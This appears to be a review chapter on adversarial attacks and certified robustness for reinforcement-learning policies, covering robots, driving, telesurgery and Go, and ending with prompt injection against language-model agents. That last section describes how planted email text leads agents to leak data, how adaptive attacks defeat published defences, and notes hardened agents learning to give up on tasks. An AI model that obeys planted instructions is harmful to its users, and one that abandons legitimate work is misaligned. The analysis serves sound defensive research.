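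The attacker may adapt to everything that has happened so far in the episode. Kumar and colleagues proved that the worst case is still simple. The attacker uses the entire budget on one coordinate of the first observation, and success depends only on the noise in that coordinate. No real task looks like this, but the example shows that nobody can improve the formula without assuming something about the environment or the policy.

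Kumar and colleagues certified reward, but the theorem covers any yes-or-no fact about the episode, so "success" can mean that no safety violation occurred. A tester can then run the smoothed policy without an attacker, count violations, and obtain a guarantee against every attacker within B. The table shows the share of episodes guaranteed, with 95 percent confidence, to be free of violations if the tester saw no violations.

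| Test episodes, all without a violation | No attack | B = σ | B = 2σ | B = 4σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 94.2% | 71.6% | 33.4% | 0.8% |
| 299 | 99.0% | 90.8% | 62.8% | 4.7% |
| 10,000 | 99.97% | 99.2% | 92.4% | 28.5% |

This is an advantage over attacks, where 299 safe episodes are evidence about only one attacker. The difficulty is that the budget B has to be very large. Most of the attacks on robots described earlier can change every coordinate by ε at every step, so covering them over H steps with d coordinates requires B to be at least ε√(dH). For HalfCheetah, which has 17 coordinates and a usual ε of 0.15, B must be at least about 19.6 over 1,000 steps. The budget applies to rescaled inputs that normally vary by around 1, so noise with σ equal to B would hide them.

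Kumar and colleagues likewise found that their certificates did not scale with the length of a game. They certified Cartpole, Mountain Car, a shortened Freeway and a version of Pong that ends after one point, usually about 100 steps. Each certificate took 10,000 episodes. On Pong and Cartpole, the reward they guaranteed against any attack within the budget was higher than what an undefended policy earned under one actual attack.

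### Certifying one action at a time

Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, also use Gaussian noise, but they average the network's action values over many noisy copies of each observation. The smoothed policy takes the action with the highest average. That action cannot change if the attacker moves the observation by less than the certified radius

r = (σ/2) × [ Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂) ],

where q₁ and q₂ are the averages for the best two actions, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. With σ = 0.1, q₁ = 0.7 and q₂ = 0.5, the radius is 0.026. More noise raises σ but usually brings the two averages closer together, so the best setting depends on the task.

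The rescaling requires the smallest and largest values the network can output. Wu and colleagues estimate these from a sample of states and clip the network's outputs to that range, so the radius applies to the clipped, smoothed policy, not the original network.

A radius for each action gives a guarantee for the whole episode only if every radius exceeds ε. In Pong, the radius rose and fell in a regular cycle during play, so the guarantee depends on the smallest radii in that cycle. Kumar and colleagues make the same objection to certifying actions at all. A Pong player's actions hardly matter while the ball is moving away, but the proof fails if even one of them has a radius of ε or less.

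Wu and colleagues get round this by searching. At each state they list the actions an attacker could cause, follow every one, and take the lowest total reward of any path. The search works only in a deterministic environment, where an action always has the same result, and the number of paths can grow very quickly. The certificates were strong in Freeway, where the policy tolerated a lot of noise, but in Pong they were useful only for weak attacks.

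They also ran gradient attacks on the policies they had certified. Over a wide range of budgets, the certified reward equalled the reward under attack, so it was the exact worst case. In other cases, policies that did equally well under attack had very different certificates. When a policy does well under attack but has a poor certificate, the proof may be loose or the attack may be weak. Kumar and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right when their smoothed policies withstood an attack far better than they had certified.

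More recent work has changed what the certificate measures. An average reward can hide rare disasters, so Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, certify a quantity that also falls when reward varies a lot from one episode to the next. If X is the total reward and β is a negative number that sets the aversion to risk, it is

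(1/β) log E[ exp(βX) ] ≈ E[X] + (β/2) Var[X].

They found that training a policy to be somewhat risk-averse generally raised its certificate, while too much caution lowered it again.

Li and colleagues' proof assumes that the attacker alters only the first observation. Kumar and colleagues had proved that this is the worst case for the kind of budget they used, but Li and colleagues assume it for other kinds too. The certificate is also weak unless the noise is large compared with the attack. Li and colleagues used σ = 0.05 on LunarLander. By their formula, if the budget limits the sum of the absolute changes, a budget of 0.2 lets the attacker move up to 95 percent of the probability, so the certificate can exclude very little.

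### Certifying that the true state stays safe

Liu and colleagues' general bound concerns safety cost, but the other methods are designed to certify actions, values or reward. *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks* (Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik, 2022) certifies safety directly. It uses the cars' true positions to define a state as unsafe if there is a collision or another vehicle is within one unit of distance.

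Their controller has two networks. One estimates the positions of nearby cars from an image, and the other chooses an action from those positions. The certification needs a known starting state, a simulator and a budget ε.

1. Find a range that contains every position estimate the attacker could cause by changing the image within ε.
2. Find every action that the second network could choose from an estimate in that range.
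3. Simulate each of these actions from the true state.
4. Repeat from each new state until the time horizon.
5. If no path reaches an unsafe state, certify ε and try a larger value. Otherwise, report the last value that passed.

The result is a budget within which no sequence of false images can make the car unsafe before the horizon. The proof is sound if the first two steps never miss a possible action. Those steps may also include actions that no attacker could cause, so a safe policy can fail to get a certificate.

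Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik tested horizons of 5, 10 and 15 steps in three simulated traffic scenarios. At ten steps, the search visited fewer than one in 10,000 of the possible nodes because the tree branches only where the attacker can change the action.

Neither ordinary training nor standard adversarial training produced a meaningful certificate. Only policies trained with bounds on the network's outputs in the loss got one, for budgets of one to three brightness levels. The most consistent of these methods applied the bounds to the position estimates as well as the action values. A developer who wants a certificate therefore has to plan for it before training.

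### What breaks a certificate in use

The proof may cover a policy that nobody deploys. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) reports an average certified radius of 0.207 for its smoothing baselines, with noise of σ = 0.10. But smoothing lowered the success rate without an attack to about 65 percent, so the paper recommends deploying the unsmoothed policy, to which the certified radius does not apply. The paper treats the certificate only as a check on how smooth that policy is.

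The set of allowed perturbations may also be wrong. For a sensor with Gaussian errors, Everett and colleagues suggest setting ε to two standard deviations, which covers about 95 percent of readings. The chance that 100 independent readings all stay inside that range is less than 1 percent. A deliberate attacker has no reason to stay inside it. For example, replaying a camera frame from ten steps earlier can change the image by far more than any ε in these proofs.

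Certificates depend on the dynamics in different ways. The method of Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik needs a simulator that predicts the exact result of every action, and in their highway simulation the other cars keep a constant speed. If a real driver brakes, the car may enter a state that the search didn't cover. Policy smoothing needs no model of the dynamics, but the success rate p comes from test episodes, so a guarantee based on episodes on dry roads doesn't extend to icy ones.

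A proof over a short horizon does not cover what happens afterward. A car may be safe for all 15 certified steps but end them too close to the vehicle ahead to stop in time. An operator could certify again at every step, but each new proof has to start from the true state, which the car does not have access to while under attack.

Finally, a certificate may bound the wrong quantity. For example, a proof that the maximum-reward attack could not lower the reward of Liu and colleagues' undefended Car-Run policy would have held even while the car broke its safety limits on nearly every step.

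## Do small numerical perturbations resemble real attacks?

Most of the tests and proofs so far let an attacker change every number in an observation by up to ε at every time step. Real attackers seldom have that power. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) points out that a pedestrian can affect a car's camera image only through physically possible actions, and so can't add noise to chosen pixels or make a building disappear.

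Defenders of small perturbations usually argue that a worst-case bound holds whatever causes the error. If the safety cost stays below κ for every false observation within ε, it also stays below κ when a worn sensor produces errors of that size. This argument is right for a proof but weaker for a test, because a policy that fails under attack may still cope well with a faulty sensor.

An attack can change a policy's action much more than random errors of the same size. Suppose a simple controller's action is the sum of d readings. An attacker who shifts every reading by ε in the same direction changes the action by dε. Independent random errors drawn uniformly between −ε and ε mostly cancel, so their sum has a standard deviation of only ε√(d/3). The attack therefore changes the action √(3d) times as much as typical random errors do, which is about 7 times for the 17 readings of the simulated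 HalfCheetah and about 670 times for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. A miscalibrated sensor falls somewhere between the two, because its errors point the same way at every step but nobody chose the direction.

The bound also leaves out larger errors that are easy to cause, such as a frozen camera or the delayed frames described earlier.

### Real driving data

In *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks*, Mohan, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained three networks as driving policies on recordings from intersections in Ingolstadt, Germany, and tested them on live sensor data in an Audi Q8. Two learned by copying expert drivers directly. The third also learned to fool a separate network trained to distinguish its paths from the experts'.

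Each network received 97 numbers: 4 for the car's own motion, 3 for its position in the lane and the lane's shape, 80 for the ten nearest road users, and 10 that mark which of the ten road-user slots are in use. It used these to predict the car's path over the next 20 steps.

Without an attack, the predicted end point was on average less than 9 centimetres from the true one. With ε = 0.05, a one-step gradient attack raised this error to between 1.9 and 3.0 metres, depending on the network and the intersection, and a ten-step attack raised it to between 5.3 and 8.0 metres. No network was consistently more robust than the others.

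The car and the data were real, but the attack was artificial. It changed the 97 numbers directly, assuming the attacker had already got past the software that produces them. It could also set the ten slot markers, which are always 0 or 1 in normal use, to 0.05 or 0.95. A one-line check would reject those values.

Mohan and colleagues also applied the same ε to every number in its raw units. A change of 0.05 in the distance to another car is 5 centimetres, but the same change in lane curvature, if it is in the usual unit of one over metres, makes a straight road look like a bend with a radius of 20 metres. Turning sharply would be the right response to that reading. They leave attacks on separate groups of features to future work, so nobody can yet tell how much of the 8 metres came from physically small changes.

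The predictions were not used to steer the car, so an 8-metre error does not mean the car would have left its lane by 8 metres. A car steered by the predictions would follow the first part of the path, take new readings and predict again. This might correct the error, or it might let a persistent attacker increase it. The measure also does not reflect danger, since a path that ends 8 metres too far along the correct lane scores the same as one that ends 8 metres into oncoming traffic.

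### A surgical robot's video

Telesurgery gives an attacker a more plausible way to alter what a policy sees, because the video travels over a network between the robot and a surgeon in another place. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who alters that video but can't change the robot's commands or joint readings. By contrast, the attacker of Fan and colleagues' wheeled robot had to change numbers inside the perception software.

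The robot was a research version of the da Vinci surgical system, working on soft models of tissue. In one task, debridement, it picked up a piece of foam and dropped it in a container. In the other, it pushed a suturing needle through a raised wound. Jin and colleagues trained three kinds of policy to copy a human operator: ACT, Diffusion Policy and π0. π0 is a vision-language-action model, which takes images and a text instruction and outputs robot movements.

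They compared three attacks, all of which used the policy's parameters.

- The fixed attack calculates one perturbation in advance and adds it to every frame.
- The online attack runs projected gradient descent on each frame as it arrives.
- The photometric attack trains a small network in advance, which then produces a new perturbation for each frame. It has no ε. A penalty in training keeps the result close to a change in lighting.

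The table gives the number of successful runs out of ten when the attacker only wanted to disrupt the task.

| Task and policy | No attack | Random noise | Fixed | Online | Photometric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debridement, ACT | 9 | 9 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Debridement, Diffusion Policy | 9 | 8 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Debridement, π0 | 7 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Suturing, ACT | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Suturing, Diffusion Policy | 7 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
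| Suturing, π0 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Random noise had almost no effect, as we would expect from the simple controller for an input with this many pixels. Failures under attack included grippers overshooting their target and needles snapping, though Jin and colleagues counted completed tasks, not injuries.

Despite the zeros in its column, the online attack is far too slow for live video against the two larger policies, where it needed three to five seconds per frame. It needed about a tenth of a second per frame against ACT. The photometric attack needed less than 20 milliseconds against all three policies.

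Jin and colleagues also tried to push one joint in a chosen direction. The robots failed nearly as often as before, but the attacker had little control over how they failed. Only the photometric attack had a clear effect in the intended direction. It shifted the joint by only 1.9 to 4.6 percent of its normal movement per step in debridement, and by less than 1 percent in suturing, where the tissue resisted, though small biases can add up over many steps.

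All of this assumes that the attacker has the policy's parameters, which is realistic for published policies. Photometric perturbations calculated for ACT also disrupted π0 on the same task, but the fixed ones transferred poorly.

Other attacks on vision-language-action models need no access to the video. Jin and colleagues cite work that places specially designed patches or textured objects in front of the robot's camera. A visitor to a warehouse could place such a patch. The patch is visible and changes a few pixels a lot, so it falls outside any small ε.

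### Changes in lighting

Ordinary changes in lighting can also exceed a small ε. If switching on a lamp makes a room 10 percent brighter, a pixel at level 200 rises by 20 levels. The usual budget in the Atari experiments was one level, so neither attacks nor certificates within that budget cover this change.

The photometric attack comes closer, but it isn't quite a change in lighting. Its penalty measures how far the altered image is from the nearest image that a change of brightness, contrast or gamma (a curve that mostly affects the mid-tones) could produce. Some difference remains and may be what misleads the policy. Trials with the brightness change alone would settle this, but Jin and colleagues report none.

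Ezgi Korkmaz found that adversarially trained policies can be less robust to natural visual changes than policies with ordinary training. This could happen, for example, in a controller that sees only two pixels. Pixel A darkens when a painted line passes under it, and pixel B always shows bare road. The controller can detect the line from the difference A − B or from A alone.

| What the controller uses | Largest error from an attack of size ε | Error if the whole image darkens by b |
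|---|---|---|
| A − B | 2ε | 0 |
| A alone | ε | b |

Training against attacks of size ε favours using A alone, because dropping the subtraction halves the worst error. But the subtraction protected the controller from changes in lighting. This is only a possible mechanism, and real networks may fail for other reasons.

A defender of adversarial training could fairly answer that it was never meant to cover lighting, and that developers can add brightness changes to the training set. But its protection then depends on developers guessing which natural changes will occur.

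Jin and colleagues adversarially trained an ACT policy for debridement against all three attacks. It succeeded in 3 of 10 runs without an attack, down from 9, and in none under the photometric attack. We can't learn much about lighting in particular from a policy that fails this often on clean images.

They also tried JPEG compression, which discards fine detail in an image but keeps its overall tone. The policy's successes rose from 6 to 8 runs out of 10 under the fixed attack and from 0 to 3 under the online attack, but stayed at 0 under the photometric attack. With ten runs each, the gain under the fixed attack could easily be luck. The attacks also didn't account for the compression, so an attacker who knew about it might do better.

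### Would anyone notice?

One reason to keep ε small is that a human supervisor might spot a larger change. Jin and colleagues tested this informally by having nine students from their laboratory watch recordings of attacked debridement runs and press a key when anything looked wrong.

On average, the students took 1.8 seconds to notice the online attack, 5.2 seconds for the photometric attack and 6.3 seconds for the fixed one. They caught the online attack quickly because its calculations made the video stutter, which a faster computer would prevent. With the other two, they tended to press the key after the gripper had drifted away or missed its grasp, so they mostly noticed the robot's behaviour and not the altered picture. By then the gripper may already have caused harm, as the attacks moved it between 12 and 43 millimetres from its normal path. The students also knew to look for something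 abnormal, unlike a surgeon in a routine operation.

Software can do better than the eye because it can add up weak evidence over time. Let D be the total variation distance between the sequences of readings with and without an attack. A detector that raises a false alarm in a share f of normal runs can catch at most a share f + D of attacked runs. Suppose a sensor has Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, and an attacker shifts each of n readings by ε in the same direction. If the detector knows what the readings should be apart from the noise, perhaps from a second sensor, then

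D = 2Φ( √n ε / 2σ ) − 1,

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. With ε = σ/10, D is 0.04 after one reading, 0.38 after 100 and 0.89 after 1,000. A shift that nobody could see in a single reading becomes fairly obvious in a long recording.

A very large change can also be impossible to detect. For example, a robot might read the label on each bottle and put acids in one cabinet and bases in another, with equal numbers of each arriving in random order. If an attacker makes every acid label read as "base" and every base label read as "acid", every bottle goes into the wrong cabinet. But the robot still reads "acid" half the time and still goes to the cabinet that matches its reading. If it never inspects the cabinets' contents, its record of readings and actions has the same probabilities as it would without the attack. D is therefore zero, and no detector that relies on this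 record can do better than chance.

Illusory attacks are attacks that keep the whole sequence plausible. They are limited by D, a different limit from ε. In the bottle example, the only remedy is information the attacker doesn't control, such as a chemical test at the cabinet.

Adding a detector to a policy therefore means changing the test too. The attacker should know about the detector and try to stay below its threshold, as in Jiang and colleagues' attack, which discarded any false observation that would have triggered a monitor. The tester also has to measure what happens after an alarm. A surgical robot can perhaps stop and hand over to the surgeon, but a car on a motorway can't simply stop, and false alarms may be dangerous.

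### Opponents who only act in the world

Some attackers can't falsify anything and can only mislead the policy by how they behave, so a detector has no false reading to find. Gleave and colleagues studied this case with pairs of competing simulated robots.

In one game, a humanoid runner has to get past a humanoid blocker. Each robot observes its own joints and the position of its opponent's joints. The runner had learned by self-play, training against many earlier versions of its opponent, which was meant to make it robust to different opponents. Gleave and colleagues froze the runner and used reinforcement learning to train a new blocker against it. As with the learned attacker on observations, freezing the victim turns the attacker's problem into an ordinary decision process. The new blocker could play against the runner any number of times but could not read its parameters. It trained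 for less than 3 percent as many steps as the runner had.

The new blocker falls to the ground and stays there in a contorted position, and the runner usually falls over without being touched. To find out why, Gleave and colleagues gave the runner a fixed, false reading of its opponent's position. The table shows how often the blocker won.

| Runner | Normal blocker wins | Adversarial blocker wins |
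|---|---|---|
| Original | 47% | 86% |
| Unable to see its opponent | 78% | 1% |
| Retrained against both blockers | 57% | about 10% |

A runner that can't see its opponent does worse against a normal blocker but almost never loses to the adversarial one, so the attack works through what the runner sees. Strange behavior alone doesn't explain the attack's success, since blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1 percent of the time.

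The attack doesn't always work. In a sumo game, where a player who falls over loses, the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. It beat one victim in 88 percent of games but did worse than normal opponents against two others. It also did poorly against four-legged robots, which have fewer joints for their opponents to see.

Retraining the runner protected it against that blocker. Gleave and colleagues then trained new blockers against the retrained runners, and these won at least as often as the first. But they won by tripping the runner, which is closer to ordinary blocking. Retraining may have removed one kind of weakness and left a more ordinary one.

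*Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that an attack can come from neutral agents in the victim's environment, not just from opponents. A defence called PATROL worked with one victim and one attacker, but failed against attackers retrained in different numbers.

### Go programs

These simulated robots were below human ability, so they might have been vulnerable because they played poorly. That explanation does not apply to the best programs for Go, a board game in which players surround territory and capture groups of stones, because those programs are far stronger than people. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attack on KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The attacker lures KataGo into building a ring of stones around a small group, and KataGo misjudges the ring's safety until it is too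 late to save it.

This "cyclic" attacker plays so badly that human amateurs can beat it, but it won 97 percent of its games against a 2022 version of KataGo. One member of the research team learned the method and beat several top programs without a computer's help.

Such a flaw should be easy to fix in Go, because the program receives the exact board position, the attacker can only make legal moves, and people can explain the trick to a beginner. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences.

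1. KataGo's developers added positions from cyclic attacks to its training games.
2. Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which they trained KataGo against the latest attacker and then trained the attacker against the new KataGo.
3. They built a new Go program with a transformer in place of KataGo's convolutional network, in case the flaw came from the way such networks process a board piece by piece.

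The first two defences worked well against the attackers used to train them. The table shows the results after Tseng and colleagues trained new attackers against the finished programs. "Visits" measures how much a program searches before each move, and KataGo is already superhuman at 64 visits.

| Defence | New attack | Visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added positions, December 2023 network | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
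| Added positions, December 2023 network | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Added positions, May 2024 network | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Cyclic, built on the attackers from earlier rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, which was new, KataGo gives away two stones, apparently expecting to capture one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture. The other attacks were all variations on the ring attack. To a person they look almost the same and are equally easy to stop, but a program that had learned to handle one often failed against the next.

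The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained attacker won only 4 percent of its games when the program searched 4,096 positions per move. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by FAR.AI, the institute behind much of the work, reports that the 65 percent in the table falls to 27 percent when the program searches 65,536 positions per move. But the separately trained attacker used less than 5 percent of the computation that had gone into its victim. In the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them, so Tseng and colleagues suggest that faster ways to find varied attacks might eventually make the defence work.

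KataGo has changed since those tests. Its site lists stronger networks from March and April 2026, and AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, describes a new transformer-based KataGo design in an undated notice, *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*. The 2024 result gives little reason to expect that a transformer alone removes the flaw, but that result came from a different and weaker network.

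Ke Jie, a Chinese professional with eight world titles, still regards the weakness as real. He said in a livestream that people can beat the best programs by "playing dumb", even after giving the program a nine-stone head start, according to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). He described chaotic play that leads the program along until it collapses, which sounds much like the published attacks. However, he gave no game records or win rates, and the newest KataGo network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024.

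## Do the same tests work for language-model agents?

A language-model agent is a large language model that can use tools. Given a user's request, it calls a tool to search the web, read email or run code, then reads the result and decides what to do next. It is therefore a policy, like a robot's controller. But many of its observations are text written by strangers, so an attacker may only need to send an email rather than break into a sensor or a video link.

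### Prompt injection as an observation attack

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in content that an agent will read while working for someone else. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026), a report on the model's safety tests, gives the example of an email containing a hidden request for the last month of internal messages. When the user asks the agent to summarise the inbox, the agent reads the hidden request and may forward the messages as if the user had asked it to. Documents, support tickets, logs and tool outputs can also carry these instructions, according to *NetInjectBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that manage computer networks.

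The terms used for robots carry over as follows.

| Term | Robot | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| True state | Position and speed | Contents of mailboxes, files and accounts |
| Observation | Sensor readings | The user's request, web pages, emails and tool outputs |
| Action | Steering or joint torque | A reply or a tool call |
| Attacker's choice | A false reading | Text planted where the agent will read it |
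| Budget | At most ε per coordinate | Where, how much and how often the attacker can write |
| Reward | Progress on the task | The user's task completed |
| Safety cost | Collisions, speeding | The attacker's aim carried out |

Unlike a false GPS reading, which misreports the car's position, a planted email really is in the mailbox and the agent reads it correctly. In this respect, the attacker is more like the humanoid blocker that made a runner fall by lying on the ground. But the user's money and files don't change until the agent acts, so the harm still comes through the policy's action.

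The attacker also has less control over timing. Unlike most attackers who target robots, one who sends an email writes it once, often without knowing what the user will ask or what else is in the inbox.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A budget ε requires a distance between observations, and nobody has a useful one for text. Deleting "not" from "do not pay this invoice" reverses the meaning, while adding a page of small talk may not change it at all. A certificate that covers every observation within ε therefore has no direct counterpart for text. Testers have to limit the attacker in other ways, and *AgentDojo* (2024), an early and widely used benchmark, suggests limiting the length or format of the planted text.

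The worst case is also harder to find because the attacker's options are open-ended. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and an attacker can't shift a token slightly in the direction of a gradient. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) describe a well-known gradient method that takes 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512) to optimise about 20 tokens, and they consider such methods still unreliable. People still outperform algorithms at attacking language models, whereas simple algorithms are far better than people at finding harmful inputs for image classifiers.

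The most important difference is that a language-model agent receives instructions and data through the same channel. A speed sensor can report a false speed, but it can't give the car a new destination. An agent receives both the user's request and the contents of a web page as text, so it may mistake a sentence on the page for a request.

The agent can't ignore every instruction it finds. A user who asks it to install a program wants it to follow the installation guide, which a stranger wrote. AgentDyn, a 2026 benchmark described in *StepGuard* (2026), therefore includes helpful instructions from third parties. It also includes longer tasks in shopping and software development. *NetInjectBench* tests the opposite risk, that an agent will change a network when the only authorisation appears in untrusted text.

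### How an injection test works

AgentDojo is a good example of how these tests work.

1. The tester sets up a simulated mailbox, bank account, travel site or office chat.
2. The agent gets a user task, such as summarising unread emails and forwarding the summary to a team leader.
3. The tester plants an instruction where a stranger's text would naturally appear, such as the body of an email. It asks for something else, such as sending calendar entries to an outside server.
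4. The agent works until it stops.
5. One program checks whether the agent finished the user's task, and another checks whether it carried out the attacker's.

The original benchmark had 97 user tasks and 629 security cases. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts more than 900 combinations. The checking programs inspect the final state of the environment, for example whether an email went out or money moved. The alternative is to have another language model judge the result, but Nasr and colleagues warn that an attack can fool the judge too.

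The test needs both scores because an agent can avoid harm by giving up whenever it reads something suspicious, just as the drone stayed safe by hardly moving. Zorz (2026) reports in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that agents hardened with standard methods sometimes learn to give up in this way.

A low attack score may also mean that the agent was incompetent. AgentDojo therefore also gives the agent the attacker's task as an ordinary user request. Suppose the agent completes the task 40 percent of the time when a user asks and 10 percent of the time when the instruction is hidden in an email. The injection is a quarter as effective as the open request. A more capable agent that was equally easy to mislead would have a higher attack score. WASP, a 2025 benchmark for web agents, deals with this by recording partial progress towards the attacker's goal separately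 from completion, according to *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026).

Where the instruction appears may also matter. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) tests 13 models from six providers on AgentDojo with the instruction in each of two places, to see whether a comparison between models holds in both.

### Fixed attacks and adaptive attackers

Like a robot test that uses only last year's attack, a benchmark with a fixed list of planted instructions can miss other attacks that would succeed. Nasr and colleagues showed this with 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and some against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to misuse the model. Most of the original papers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded, but Nasr and colleagues raised the success rate above 90 percent for most of the defences.

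In each round of their automated attacks, the attacker proposes candidate texts, scores the model's response to each, and uses the most promising ones to write the next batch. In one version, a second language model rewrites the candidates in an evolutionary search. In another, reinforcement learning also updates the model that writes them, as with the learned attackers used on robots.

| Defence against injection | How it works | Success of adaptive attack |
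|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Uses markers to separate trusted from untrusted text | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on injections | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A separate detector flags suspicious text | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | The same | 71% |
| MELON | Repeats the run with a harmless request and flags tool calls that recur | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

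The first two defences had let through as little as 1 percent of AgentDojo's fixed attacks, and MetaSecAlign had reported 2 percent. The rates in the table come from different tests, so they don't show which defences are stronger.

Some of these attackers had unusual advantages, but attackers with less information also succeeded. Against the detectors, for example, the search could see the detector's confidence score after each try, which an outsider normally can't. But MELON failed 76 percent of the time against an attacker who knew nothing about it. Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 people, who had limited information about the systems they were attacking. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69 percent and the people, taken together, succeeded in all of them. Because the second figure combines many people's efforts, it doesn't show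 that one person would beat the search.

### One attempt or many?

An attacker who fails can usually try again, so a success rate means little without the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With p = 2 percent, this is 18 percent after 10 attempts and 87 percent after 100.

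Real attempts are rarely independent, because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Suppose an attack never works in half the scenarios and works 10 percent of the time in the other half. Its average success rate is 5 percent, and the formula predicts that 50 attempts will succeed in 92 percent of scenarios. The true figure is just under 50 percent, because more attempts don't help in the hard half.

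The next table compares the formula with results for three Claude models. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the Opus 5 figures come from Anthropic's Fable 5.1 system card. The Opus 4.6 figures, from February 2026, come from VentureBeat and are for an agent that operates a computer through its screen.

| Model | Success per attempt | Attempts allowed | Predicted if independent | Measured |
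|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 5, fixed attacks | 0.4% | 15 | 6% | 4.8% |
| Opus 5, trained attacker | 2.7% | 200 | 99.6% | 67.5% |

The formula is nearly right for a few attempts but greatly overestimates the attacker's success over many, as we would expect if attacks succeed early in the easy scenarios and keep failing in the hard ones. It can also underestimate success when the attacker learns from each failure, because later attempts are then more likely to succeed than the first.

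The outcomes of attacks on different victims can also depend on each other. Suppose one injection in a thousand works, and an attacker sends a different one to each of 1,000 inboxes read by the same kind of agent. On average, one agent will follow the injected instructions, and the chance that at least one does is 63 percent. If the attacker sends the same email to all 1,000 inboxes, the average is still one, but the email will probably fail everywhere, and if it works, it may work in nearly all of them.

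### Results from late 2026

The security firm Gray Swan runs public competitions in which people try to inject instructions into agents. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe the competition behind Gray Swan's benchmark. Their co-authors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government institutes that test AI. The version of the benchmark in the Fable 5.1 system card has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, which were chosen because they worked on several models.

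These attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1 on the first attempt 0.1 percent of the time, and within 15 attempts 1.0 percent of the time. The 15-attempt rate was 9.2 percent for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer, and between 24 and 53 percent for most others. The card leaves out models that the competitors had attacked directly, because attacks tailored to a model make it look worse than the rest.

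These low figures are for a fixed set of attacks. Gray Swan also trained an automated attacker, Shade, on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged on newer ones with 200 attempts per scenario. For the September card it built a stronger version, trained for longer and on more varied attacks. Each cell gives the share of attempts that succeeded, then the number of scenarios with at least one success. "Probes" are software that inspects tool results for planted instructions before the model acts on them.

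| Model, with reasoning enabled | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% / 7 | 19.5% / 36 | 15.8% / 35 |
| Opus 5 | 2.7% / 27 | 90.9% / 40 | 18.2% / 40 |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.3% / 31 | 56.9% / 38 | 12.8% / 36 |
| Fable 5 | 9.7% / 31 | 86.9% / 40 | 34.1% / 39 |

Opus 5 was the second most robust model under the earlier attacker and the least robust under the stronger one. The policy and the scenarios were the same, so a buyer who chose between these models using the earlier attacker's results would have been misled because that attacker was weak. VentureBeat reported in February that attacks on Opus 4.6 in a coding environment failed every time, but that result calls for the same caution because a stronger attacker might have succeeded.

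The probes cut the attacker's success rate per attempt against Opus 5 from 91 to 18 percent, but the attacker still succeeded in every scenario within 200 attempts. The probes therefore help a lot if the operator can block an attacker after a few failures, and very little otherwise.

The Fable 5.1 row combines results from two models, because an older model, Opus 4.8, answers when a filter for cybersecurity content flags a request. Opus 4.8 handled about 64 percent of the requests in the stronger test and accounted for all of the successful attacks, so attacks on it succeeded nearly nine times in ten. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. This is encouraging but doesn't settle how robust Fable 5.1 is, because the filter may have removed the most dangerous attacks before they reached the model. For customers, the relevant figure without probes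 is still 56.9 percent, since they get the whole system.

Anthropic calls this test deliberately permissive because real attackers usually don't know how the target is set up, and repeated attempts make them more likely to be noticed. But anyone can practise on their own copy of a public product and send only the attack that worked.

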